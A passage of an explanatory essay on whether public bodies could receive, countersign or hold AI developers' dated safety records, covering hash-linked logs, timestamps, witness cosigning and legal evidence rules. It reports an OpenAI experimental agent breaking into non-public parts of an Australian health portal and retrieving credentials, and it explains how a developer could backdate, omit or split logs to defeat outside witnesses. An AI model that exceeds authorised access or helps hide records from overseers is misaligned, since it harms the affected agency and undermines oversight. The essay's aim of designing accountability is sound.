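# Regulators and AI safety institutes as countersigners or recipients of AI developers' dated safety records

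## What dated safety records are and why a developer's own dates can be doubted

Companies that build advanced AI models keep safety records, which are dated documents or log entries that state a test result, a risk judgement, an approval or an incident. A typical record names the version of the model, the test, the score and the person who approved the release. An incident record describes what a model did, when it did it, and when staff found out. Outsiders usually see these records late, if at all, after a regulator, a court or a journalist has asked for them, and they then have to take the dates on trust. They would not have to if a witness, meaning a party outside the developer, could confirm that a record existed by a certain time. Several governments already have bodies that receive documents from AI developers or test their models, and the question is whether any of them could serve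 as a witness.

The date on a safety record can matter as much as its content. Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for judging and limiting severe risks from their models. If the framework requires a test before release, the date of the test result shows whether the developer followed that rule. Dates can also matter legally. A California statute, for example, gives developers a fixed number of days to report an incident after discovering it, so the discovery date determines whether a report was late.

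A safety result recorded after a release might still be correct, but it could not have stopped the release. By then the staff know which answer the company needs, and an unwelcome answer means withdrawing a product that customers already use. A judgement made before the release is therefore better evidence that someone was prepared to block it.

### The 3 March example

Suppose that on 3 March a member of a developer's safety team records that a new model is below the danger threshold in the company's framework. The company releases the model on 10 March. In September a former employee says that someone wrote the record after the release and dated it 3 March. That would be backdating, which means giving a record a date earlier than the day it was made.

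A company accused of backdating a safety record can point to the date in the file, but anyone could have typed it. The file's "created" stamp comes from a computer's clock, which an administrator can reset. The company may also have emails from that week and employees who remember the test. These things count for something, since a forger would have to make all of them agree, but the company controls the email servers and pays the employees. Even if the accusation were false, the company could not prove it conclusively, so an honest developer has its own reason to want a witness.

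### Hashes, signatures and linked logs

Software engineers have standard tools for showing that a file has not changed, but these tools alone don't prove that a developer's dates are correct. The reason is easiest to see by introducing the tools one at a time.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. Changing "3 March" to "4 March" in the file produces a fingerprint that looks nothing like the old one. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the text, but someone who guesses the text can hash the guess and check whether the fingerprints match.

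A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The signer combines the key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not when they signed it. It also doesn't verify any date written in the file, so a developer that signs a record on 20 March can first put any date it likes in it.

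Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes a similar point about the records that an AI agent's own software keeps of its actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, for instance by running commands or browsing websites. The signature on such a record shows which key signed it, but not whether it is true, because "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov compares these records to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder deserves more trust because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

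A linked log adds order. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so that the hash of entry number *i* is

$$h_i = H(i,\; e_i,\; h_{i-1})$$

where *H* is the hash function, *e* is the text of the entry and the last term is the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 213 and leaves the rest alone, its hash no longer matches the copy inside entry 214, and anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the break. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, built a log of this kind for AI-assisted work such as auditing and tested it 2,000 times. In each trial the test program edited, deleted, reordered or inserted an entry in a fresh log. The check caught all 2,000 changes.

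That result holds for a tamperer who changes an entry and stops there, but a developer that controls the whole log can also rewrite every later entry. Suppose that on 20 March the invented company's log has 400 entries, none of which mentions the test. Entry 212 is dated 2 March and entry 213 is dated 4 March. To backdate a record of the test, the company writes an entry dated 3 March and inserts it as number 213, with the hash of entry 212 inside. It renumbers the old 213 as 214, puts the new entry's hash inside it and recalculates its own hash. It then updates every later entry in the same way and uses its own key to replace any signatures. The finished log passes every check, because the checks only compare parts of the log with each other.

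Nakrani measured about 39 microseconds to record each entry in a log of 100,000 entries. At that speed, rebuilding the whole log would take only roughly four seconds on one processor core. Nakrani acknowledges this weakness and says that fixing it means storing the newest hash somewhere outside the log-keeper's control.

The newest hash is enough because each hash depends on all the earlier ones. When the developer signs it, it becomes a checkpoint, which commits the developer to every entry in its log up to that moment. If the invented company had sent a checkpoint to an outsider on the evening of 3 March, the September argument could be settled quickly. The company would produce the log as it stood that evening, and the outsider would recalculate the final hash and compare it with the checkpoint. If the company had slipped in an entry on 20 March, the hashes would not match. A checkpoint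 that the company keeps to itself adds nothing, because the company can replace it along with the log. The protocol determines what the outsider should do on receiving a checkpoint and what its own signature would then mean.

Sokolov's proposed hardware method also relies on an outsider. It uses a security chip that measures which software and which model are running and signs the measurement. In a small trial on an emulated chip, an outside checker supplied a fresh random number for each measurement, and the check failed when Sokolov replayed an old measurement under a new number. The method can therefore show that a measurement is recent, but it addresses which model ran on which machine. The disputed record of 3 March is a human judgement about a test result, and the chip cannot show when people reached that judgement.

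Even a checkpoint kept by an outsider has two limits. First, it does not make the entries true, since a developer can write a false test result on 3 March and lodge it the same day. Second, it sets only a latest possible date. It can show that a record existed by 3 March, but not that the developer knew nothing in February. A latest possible date is what an outsider needs to guard against backdating, but a developer facing an incident-reporting deadline gains by giving a discovery date that is too late. It can discover an incident in August, wait until September to log it, and lodge a valid checkpoint that evening.

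Oddities in a log can also have innocent causes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on its status page that a missing setting during a move to a new service had caused it to lose entries from the audit logs it provides to business customers. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the loss, and OpenAI learned of the loss from a customer. Those logs were not safety records, but an outsider who finds a gap in a developer's log cannot easily tell whether someone deleted the entries or a configuration error lost them. A record that staff wrote up a week late can also look much like one they invented.

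### The Medicare portal breach

A dispute over who knew what, and when, arose in Australia in 2026. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's account. The model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

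The Australian government did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing earlier training runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, another US technology company, in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

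Albanese complained about delay and did not accuse OpenAI of altering a date. The dates are still useful here because the evidence for some is much stronger than for others. The best record of them is a set of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to assemble a timeline. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. Staff first saw it at 2.12 pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI could not change any of those times, because the evidence for them is in a government mailbox.

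The discovery date has no such support, because every version of it traces back to OpenAI. OpenAI's public account put it in "mid-August", and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gave 11 August. In the Information Age timeline, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally *by* 12 August, which is again only a latest possible date. These dates are compatible, and a company trying to hide a delay would be unlikely to choose a date that left it a month to explain. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. If OpenAI had first seen signs of the breach in July, it is hard to see how Australian officials would have found out.

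It is also unclear what "discovered" should mean here. The search covered billions of runs, and Information Age reported in October that OpenAI was using its own models to help review some 50 petabytes of data. Discovery might be the moment when software flagged a run, when an employee read the flag, or when the security team was satisfied that the flag was right. Kwon said the company delayed contacting those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. A developer that thinks this way will naturally prefer the last of those moments, and under a reporting law that choice could delay the deadline by weeks.

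Even a simple count of days can be wrong if the dates come from different time zones. TechRadar counted 84 days from breach to notification, from 18 June to 10 September, but the first date is American and the second Australian. The breach happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The notification email arrived on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. The gap is 83 days on either country's calendar. The extra day made no difference to this dispute, but a one-day error could affect whether a developer met a statutory deadline.

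The email also preserved OpenAI's earlier account, though nobody seems to have planned this. In it, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. That account had changed by 28 September, when the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In the version IT-Online relayed, the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Most likely, OpenAI kept looking and found more. Because OpenAI had already sent the earlier statement to someone else, anyone with a copy can compare the two. If the first assessment had stayed on OpenAI's own servers, the company could have corrected it without leaving a trace.

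Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident. He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory disclosure framework because it would set "clear expectations", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Such a framework would need somebody to receive the disclosures. The tip-off inbox at Services Australia preserved the email's time of arrival, but it was a poor place to send disclosures because the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the email for nine days.

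### Four candidate witnesses

Four public bodies are the main candidates to witness developers' dated records. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives filings from AI developers under a state law, SB 53. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, both test AI models by agreement with their developers.

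## Receiving, countersigning, keeping and endorsing a record

A public body can do four things with a developer's safety record. It can issue a receipt acknowledging that a given file or hash reached it at a given time. It can add a countersignature, which is its own digital signature on the record or on a checkpoint of the developer's log. It can take custody by keeping a copy of the record to produce later. Or it can endorse the record by stating that the contents are true or adequate. One official could do all four, but each would let the body say something different if someone disputes the record. The table assumes that the company in the 3 March example had dealt with such a body that evening.

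| Act | What the body asserts | What it must see | What it must keep | What it could truthfully say in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | This file or hash arrived at this time | The file or its hash | A list of arrivals, or little more than its signing key if it signs its receipts | "A file with this hash reached us at 6 pm on 3 March" |
| Countersignature | At this time, we ran the checks that we have published | The hash or checkpoint, and whatever the checks require | Its signing key and the last checkpoint it signed | "The checkpoint we signed on 3 March extended the earlier ones we had signed for this company" |
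| Custody | This copy is the one that arrived | The whole file | The file and its time of arrival | "Here is the file that the company sent us on 3 March" |
| Endorsement | The contents are true or adequate | The file, the test data and perhaps the model | Its evidence and its reasons | "We examined the test and agree that the model was below the threshold" |

A receipt can be simple. The tip-off mailbox at Services Australia in effect provided one for OpenAI's email, and the agency kept that receipt. If a body signs its receipts, the developer can store them so the body doesn't have to.

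A countersignature is easier to misread, because nobody can tell from the signature alone whether an official read the record or a server signed it automatically. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, suggested collecting two signatures from each witness. One would mean only that the witness had seen a statement, and the other that the witness had validated it. A witness that could not finish its checks in time would give only the "seen" signature. A public body could sign the 3 March record as seen that evening, then endorse it with the second signature in May if its own tests agreed with the company's. If the body didn't separate the two, the company could present a routine signature as official approval of its model.

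Custody matters most when the developer doesn't want to show the record. A body that holds only a hash can confirm a file that the developer produces, but it can't recover the file if the developer claims to have lost it. The drawback of custody is that the developer has to hand over the file, and engineers have put a lot of work into methods that avoid this.

### Timestamping a single hash

A body can date a file that it never sees. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard way to do this, which engineers usually call RFC 3161. For the 3 March record it would work like this:

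1. The company computes the record's hash and sends it to a timestamping authority, along with the name of the hash method and, ideally, a large random number.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the method and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash in any other way.
3. The authority makes a token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number and a label for the policy it follows. It also repeats the random number, so that the company can tell a fresh token from a replay of an old one.
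4. The authority signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else. The company checks the token and files it with the record.

In September, the company presents the record and the token. Anyone can hash the record, compare the result with the hash in the token and check the authority's signature. The authority does not need to take part or have kept a record of the request. Tokens give the time in UTC, the international reference time, which would have prevented the one-day confusion over the Medicare notification.

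The token is incomplete as evidence. It doesn't name the company, because the authority doesn't verify who requests it. It also doesn't refer to any other token, so a reader can't tell from it how many other files the company submitted that evening.

The authority's key is another weak point. Anyone who steals it can sign tokens with any date, so Adams and colleagues say nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. They suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of every token it issues, which might help separate real tokens from forged ones. A developer can also get tokens from two authorities.

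When a timestamping authority closes and stops using its key, it must revoke its certificate, a public document that ties the key to its name. Its earlier tokens stay valid if the revocation gives closure as the reason, but they all become invalid if it gives no reason. A government that abolished such a body in a hurry could easily overlook this. Keys also become less secure with age, so someone has to timestamp old tokens again from time to time to keep them convincing.

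### Countersigning a growing log

When a company timestamps each file separately, it can choose later which files to show. A log makes this harder, because one checkpoint covers every entry. A witness that signs Tuesday's checkpoint needs to know that Tuesday's log is Monday's log with new entries added at the end. In a simple linked log, that check requires the text of every new entry.

Syta and colleagues called their general approach witness cosigning. Before publishing a statement, an organisation sends it to a group of independent witnesses, and outsiders accept it only if enough witnesses have signed. Before signing, the witnesses can run simple checks, such as whether the stated time is roughly right and whether a log entry contains the correct hash of the previous one. Engineers have since applied the idea to transparency logs, append-only public lists used, for example, to expose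 falsely issued website certificates. Sigsum, a design for such logs, includes a variant of witness cosigning.

Many of these logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree. The log-keeper hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash remains. This final hash is the root, and it goes into the checkpoint. For a log of four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

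$$R_4 = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company shows the entry and supplies two other hashes, *h*₄ and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. A checker can then calculate the root and compare it with the signed checkpoint. Each time the log doubles in size, this inclusion proof grows by just one hash. A log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof comes to

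$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

This is about as much data as a hundred words of plain text.

A consistency proof uses the same tree to show that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the witness signed the four-entry root on Monday, and by Tuesday the log has eight entries. The new root is

$$R_8 = H(R_4, N)$$

where *N* is the combined hash of the four new entries. The company sends the new root and *N*. The witness takes Monday's root from its own files, combines it with *N* and checks that the result equals the new root. If the company had altered entry 3 overnight, the left half of its tree would no longer match Monday's root, and it could not find any value of *N* that would make the calculation work. The witness would refuse to sign without having seen a single entry.

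The proof needs more hashes when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree, but it remains short. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which six hashes connect a log of 20 entries to a later version with 104.

A server can check and countersign a log without staff. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, the log sends the countersigning server, called a witness, its new checkpoint, the size of the log when that witness last signed, and a consistency proof. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the old size with its own records and then checks the proof. If the proof fails, the witness must not sign, though it may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct. If the proof is good, the witness saves the new checkpoint and then returns a timestamped signature.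 It saves first because a server that signed and then crashed could lose its record of what it had signed. The witness only has to store the latest checkpoint for each log.

Suppose the company in the 3 March example had used such a witness, which signed a checkpoint covering 396 entries on 19 March. If the company inserted the false record as number 213 on 20 March and rebuilt the log, the witness would refuse to sign because no proof could connect the rebuilt log to the 19 March checkpoint. The company could instead add the record at the end, as number 401, with "3 March" typed inside it. The witness would sign this version because nothing earlier had changed. But anyone who later checked the record's place in the log would see that it came after 400 others and that no checkpoint covered it before 20 March.

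Transparency logs are usually public, but a developer's safety log would not be. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) adapts the method to private logs. The company keeps the log on its own machines and shares only the checkpoints. The proposal is one author's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet but has not adopted this draft as one. It still makes a distinction that a public body would need in its own rules. A witness that only timestamps a checkpoint confirms that the checkpoint existed by that time. To confirm continuity, the witness must also check that the checkpoint extends the last one it accepted.

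Mih would also make developers declare the longest interval they will leave between checkpoints, so that a witness notices when one is missing. The interval also limits how far a company can backdate a record without anyone being able to prove it. That limit is about a day if the company sends checkpoints nightly and about a month if it sends them monthly.

Mih's draft is stricter than the Transparency Log Witness Protocol when a new checkpoint doesn't start from the last one the witness signed. The draft requires the witness to treat this as evidence that the log has changed, never as an error to retry. Under the protocol, the witness replies with the log size it last signed, and the log can try again with a proof from there. The protocol's approach seems better for a public body. If the body's server is down on Monday night, Tuesday's checkpoint will refer to one the body never received.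 Read literally, Mih's rule would require the body to treat this as evidence that an honest company had changed its log, unless the company had sent Monday's checkpoint first.

### Receipts from a log that the body runs

The public body could also keep the log itself. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. They designed it for software suppliers, but their examples of suitable statements include security test results and release approvals, which are similar to the records AI developers keep.

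To register the 3 March record, the company would sign it and attach a label giving the company's name and the subject, such as the model version. The body would check the label against its registration policy, which might require a known company and a valid signature. It would then add the signed record to its log and return a receipt in the form of a signed inclusion proof. In the procedure Steele and colleagues describe, the checker calculates the root from the record and the hashes in the receipt, then verifies the body's signature on that root. The checker can do this without contacting the body.

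The body doesn't have to read the record, and the company may encrypt it. But an encrypted copy is a weak form of custody if only the company has the key. The body can produce the file in September, but the company can still refuse to decrypt it.

The labels make the log more useful than timestamps alone, because the body can see how many records a company has registered about a model even if it can't open them. But they also reveal more than intended. Steele and colleagues warn that a receipt can reveal the length of the log, so if a log contained only breach notices, each new receipt would show how many breaches came before. The body would also become a log-keeper that others have to trust. It could remove an entry under political pressure or show different versions of the log to different people, so it would need witnesses of its own.

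### Testing the acts on hard cases

Suppose the test on 3 March put the model above the danger threshold, but the staff wrote "below" and lodged the record the same day. The receipt, the countersignature and the custody copy would all be valid. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system that seals records of AI agents' actions with RFC 3161 timestamps and a Merkle log, and acknowledges that no later check will detect a false record signed by whoever holds the key. Only endorsement could detect the false entry, and only if the body examined the raw results or ran the test itself. The other acts are still of some use because they preserve what the company claimed at the time. An investigator who later found the raw results could compare them with the original claim, and the company could not quietly replace that claim with a more cautious one.

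Staff might instead run the test, dislike the result and log nothing, and that evening's checkpoint would still arrive on time and look normal. Receipts for employees could help a little. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype that issues a signed receipt whenever it records a decision about an AI request. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, so a safety tester could use one to prove that a result had once been in the system. But Beshane acknowledges that without an outside witness the operator can still drop records that it has not yet sealed into a signed batch. A tester whose manager said not to log the result would also have no receipt.

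A public body can notice a missing record only if it knows to expect one. If a rule requires a test result before every release, and a model comes out on 10 March with nothing on file, the body can see that a record is missing. It needs only receipts to do this, but without such a rule it could not notice the gap even if it kept the full records.

A more careful company could log two contradictory records on 3 March, one putting the model below the threshold and one above. The witness would sign a checkpoint that covers both. In September the company could show whichever record suited it, with a valid 640-byte proof that it was in the log on time. Timestamp tokens would not expose this, since neither token would refer to the other. A countersigned checkpoint would expose it only if somebody made the company open the whole log. The company could not then leave out the second record, because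 the hashes would no longer produce the signed root.

The two records would appear side by side in a SCITT log if the company gave them the same label, but a company that planned to cheat would probably use different labels. Keeping readable copies works best here, because the body can search its own files. Endorsement is less reliable, because an official who sees only the convenient record might endorse it in good faith. Conflicting records can also have innocent causes, since teams rerun tests and correct mistakes. The company should therefore mark a corrected record as a replacement when it logs it, so that it is clear later which record the company relied on.

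The last case is a split view, in which the company keeps two versions of its log, one with the 3 March record and one without it, and shows them to different people. A timestamping authority would stamp checkpoints from both. A witness that checks continuity would sign only one, because the other doesn't extend what it signed before. But the company could send one version to a body in California and the other to a body in London, and each would sign the version it received.

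The two bodies could discover this by comparing checkpoints. Under the *tlog checkpoint* specification, a log must never sign two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Two such checkpoints with the company's signature would be strong evidence of misconduct, unless someone had stolen the company's key. Two bodies with custody could also compare their files, though this would take longer. Neither comparison would reveal a second log that the company kept under another name and never showed to either body. Mih accepts that witnessed checkpoints cannot prove a log is the company's only one, so a rule would have to require each developer to name a single official log.

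### Requiring several signatures

Bodies don't have to compare checkpoints afterwards if each checkpoint needs several signatures to count. The *tlog cosignature* specification recommends this approach, called threshold cosigning, as a defence against split views. In a three-of-five arrangement, five bodies act as witnesses and a checkpoint counts once any three have signed it.

This also helps with ordinary failures. If one body is offline, the other four can still supply three signatures. If a government closes one, the others carry on, and the closed body's old signatures remain useful as long as people can still find its public key and trust that nobody has stolen its secret key. If a company, a hacker or a government captured one body and controlled what it signed, that body alone could not approve a backdated checkpoint or block an honest one.

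Three of five gives less protection against split views. Suppose that bodies A, B and C sign one version of the log, while C, D and E sign the other. Both versions have three signatures. An honest C would refuse to sign one of them, but if the company has captured C, both versions count. In general, if a checkpoint needs *k* signatures from *n* bodies, any two groups of signers must have at least

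$$2k - n$$

members in common. The split view works only if the company has captured all of these shared members. With three of five there may be only one, because 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder, but it also makes the system more likely to stall when bodies are offline.

| Signatures required from five bodies | Bodies that can be offline at once | Captured bodies needed to approve a backdated checkpoint | Captured bodies needed for a split view |
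|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Syta and colleagues use a standard rule: preventing split views when up to *f* witnesses are faulty requires at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses and 2*f* + 1 signatures. For one faulty witness, this means three signatures out of four. Cal OES, the AI Office, AISI and CAISI could be the four witnesses if all of them were able and willing to sign the same checkpoints.

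The arithmetic holds only if the bodies fail independently, and two bodies that answer to the same government or keep their keys with the same cloud provider might fail together. The developer also must not be free to add witnesses. Syta and colleagues point out that if anyone can join the group, an attacker can fill it with fake members, and Mih says that a witness run by the developer is only a replica of the log. Somebody other than the developer should therefore fix the list of witnesses in advance and keep a dated history of changes, so that people can tell years later whose signatures counted on a given date.

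More signatures also do nothing about a false record, a missing one or a contradictory pair, because every witness sees the same hashes. The software can handle far more witnesses than governments are likely to provide. Syta and colleagues' prototype collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. In their design, the combined signature also lists the witnesses that did not sign. If AISI had not signed the 3 March checkpoint, anyone who examined the checkpoint in September could see that and ask whether AISI's server had been down or AISI had refused.

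## Public offices that already date private records

Developers can already get an outside date for their records from commercial authorities, which sell RFC 3161 timestamps cheaply and sometimes give them away. A public office therefore has to offer something that these authorities don't. The argument for using one rests on four claims: it does not depend on the developer's money, it will still exist when a dispute comes up years later, courts trust its records more, and lying to it is a crime. Public offices have dated private documents for decades, and their experience supports some of these claims better than others.

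### Independence and the Benelux i-DEPOT

The Benelux Office for Intellectual Property (BOIP) registers trademarks for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It also runs the i-DEPOT, a service for people who may later need to prove that they had an idea by a certain date. The customer uploads a description of the idea, and the office keeps the file and issues a dated certificate. Storage costs €37 for five years or €53 for ten. At BOIP's bulk rate, a developer could deposit one checkpoint every night for roughly €4,000 a year.

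BOIP presents itself in its *FAQ* as a safer keeper of deposits than a company because it is a neutral international organisation. A treaty obliges it to hold deposits "on a strictly confidential basis", and its archives are inviolable, which generally means national authorities cannot search them. These protections would reassure a developer with trade secrets but could hinder an investigator who wanted to see a safety record.

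BOIP, however, uses a commercial company, GlobalSign, to sign the certificates, while it keeps the deposited file on its own systems. A customer who chooses the i-DEPOT for its official date therefore relies partly on a commercial signature.

An official has little advantage over a timestamping company when the task is only to issue a dated receipt. The company sees only a hash of the file, has no stake in what the file says, and would lose its other customers if anyone caught it selling false dates. A government may have closer ties to an AI developer, since it may buy the developer's models or want the developer to build its next data centre there. Independence matters more when a witness has to read a record, judge it or refuse a request.

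i-DEPOT customers also decide who can see their deposits and whether to pay for more years of storage. A company that had deposited two contradictory records could let storage of the inconvenient one expire. To prevent this, a public body that held safety records would have to set the storage period itself.

### Long life and WIPO PROOF

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, opened a timestamping service called WIPO PROOF on 27 May 2020. WIPO (2020) advertised the service as "tamper-proof evidence" that a digital file existed at a given time. The customer's browser calculated the file's hash, and WIPO, acting as its own timestamping authority, returned a signed token. Each token cost 20 Swiss francs, according to the IPKat (2020), a blog on intellectual property law.

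WIPO's member states unanimously approved its timestamping service, WIPO Proof, in October 2019. Two years later they voted to end it, and WIPO issued the last token on 31 January 2022, after 20 months of operation. WIPO said that the market had changed quickly and that it had re-evaluated the business case. Managing IP's *WIPO Proof to end in 2022 after poor demand* attributes the closure to low demand and reports the view of WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, that the organisation should not compete with the private sector. Any public body that offered plain timestamps could expect the same objection.

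Sales were poor. In answers to its member states, WIPO reported that 1,123 users had bought just over 3,000 tokens in the first year. At full price, those tokens would have brought in about 60,000 francs. The service cost 1.82 million francs from 2019 to 2021, not counting staff.

Its customers kept their evidence. WIPO promised to continue storing and checking old tokens for five years, until 31 January 2027 according to *Digital Intellectual Assets*, a page from Singapore's intellectual property office (IPOS). After that, anyone with the original file, the token and WIPO's public certificates can still check the date using free software, but a customer who has lost the file or the token cannot.

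Even a long-established office may run a dating service that doesn't last, so developers should choose receipts that anyone can check without the office's help. A service that people are legally required to use is more likely to last than one that has to attract paying customers. EU law requires officially approved commercial providers, which it calls qualified providers, to keep an up-to-date termination plan and to preserve their records after they stop trading.

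### Weight in American courts

Suppose a US federal office received the hash of the company's record on 3 March, and the September accusation ends up in federal court. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Rule 803(8) makes an exception for a public office's record of its own activities, unless the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy. The office's log of the hashes it receives fits this exception well. Whoever offers the log as evidence must also show that it is genuine. Under Rule 902, a certified copy is enough to show this, so nobody from the office has to testify.

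Rule 902(4) extends the same treatment to private documents filed in a public office, but only if the law authorised the filing. A report required by statute plainly qualifies, but a file that an office agreed to hold informally might not. Voluntary deposits would therefore be more likely to qualify if the body receiving them had a written legal power to accept them.

These rules help prove when the record arrived, which is enough for the September dispute, but they don't turn the company's statements into an official finding.

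A commercial token can also be used as evidence in the same court, with a little more paperwork. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification for copies of electronic files, which an expert can check by comparing hashes. The company must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object. These rules govern only what evidence a court may hear, and the court still decides whether to believe it. In the United States, the official's advantage is therefore simpler paperwork and any extra respect a judge or jury has for government records.

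A foreign office such as AISI would lose some of that advantage, because Rule 902(3) normally requires a foreign public document to have a further certificate confirming the signer's official position.

### The EU's presumption for qualified timestamps

Under Article 41 of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's 2014 law on electronic identification and trust services, courts must presume that a *qualified* timestamp shows the correct date and time and that nobody has altered the data since. An accuser would therefore have to prove that the company's timestamp was wrong. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it gets no presumption.

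The presumption that a timestamp is accurate applies only if its issuer has qualified status, which government offices do not hold automatically. A national supervisory body grants that status after an independent audit, and the provider must be audited again at least every two years. The provider must also tie its clock to UTC and sign or seal each timestamp so that any later change can be detected. A French court, for example, would have to presume that a qualified company's timestamp was accurate, but not one from a ministry without that status.

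This explains why BOIP uses GlobalSign, a qualified provider. The treaty behind the i-DEPOT recognises it as a means of evidence, but BOIP acknowledges that a court decides how important any piece of evidence is. WIPO PROOF's status is less clear. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, described the service as compliant with eIDAS, which is a weaker claim than calling it qualified.

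A public body can become a qualified provider. The regulation defines a provider as a natural or legal person and does not exclude the state, and Spain's state-owned royal mint is one. This would be awkward for the AI Office, which is a department of the European Commission and not a separate legal person. The EU itself would presumably have to apply and then accept supervision by one of its member states. Buying qualified timestamps, as BOIP does, would be far simpler. AISI, CAISI and Cal OES are outside the EU, so their own timestamps would count as qualified there only if the EU formally recognised them as equivalent.

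Even a qualified timestamp proves only that a record existed by the stamped date, so the presumption would not help a company that had its record stamped on 20 March.

A 2024 amendment to eIDAS created qualified electronic ledgers, which are better suited to safety logs. Courts must presume that the entries in such a ledger are intact and in the right chronological order. Here too, the presumption applies only if a qualified provider runs the ledger. A developer that kept the log on its own machines would have to go through the approval process to benefit, and it would then again be vouching for its own records.

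### Penalties for lying to an official

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the speaker is not under oath. The penalty is up to five years in prison. No comparable law specifically covers false statements to a timestamping company, although someone who used a false record to deceive investors could be guilty of fraud.

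But a company that sent a federal office only the hash of a false record would have told the office nothing about the test, so the threat of prosecution would do little. A public body could address this by requiring a short signed declaration with each deposit, naming the model and confirming that the company based its release decision on that record. An employee whose manager asked them to sign a false declaration would then have a personal reason to refuse.

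### EDGAR and backdated stock options

US companies and their executives file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, through a system called EDGAR. EDGAR records the time it accepts each filing. According to the SEC's *Request a Filing Date Adjustment* (2024), the agency denies every request to change that time.

The official filing date can differ from the date of acceptance. Under the federal regulation *Date of filing; adjustment of filing date* (eCFR), most filings begun after 5.30 pm Eastern time count as filed on the next business day. For some forms, including executives' reports of their own share dealings, the cut-off is 10 pm. An ordinary report filed at 6 pm on a Friday can therefore have a Friday acceptance time and a Monday filing date.

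The SEC can also assign an earlier filing date if technical trouble beyond the filer's control caused a delay. The filer must describe what went wrong, say when it first tried to file, and attach any emails that EDGAR sent about its attempts. The acceptance time still shows when the document arrived. A body that received safety records could likewise treat a developer's filing as on time if the body's server broke down overnight, without changing the recorded time of arrival.

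A scandal over stock options is unusually good evidence on whether prompt filing prevents backdating. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the company later picks a past date when the price was low, the option is worth more. The person who picks the date already knows what happened next, as does a safety team that writes its "pre-release" judgement after the release.

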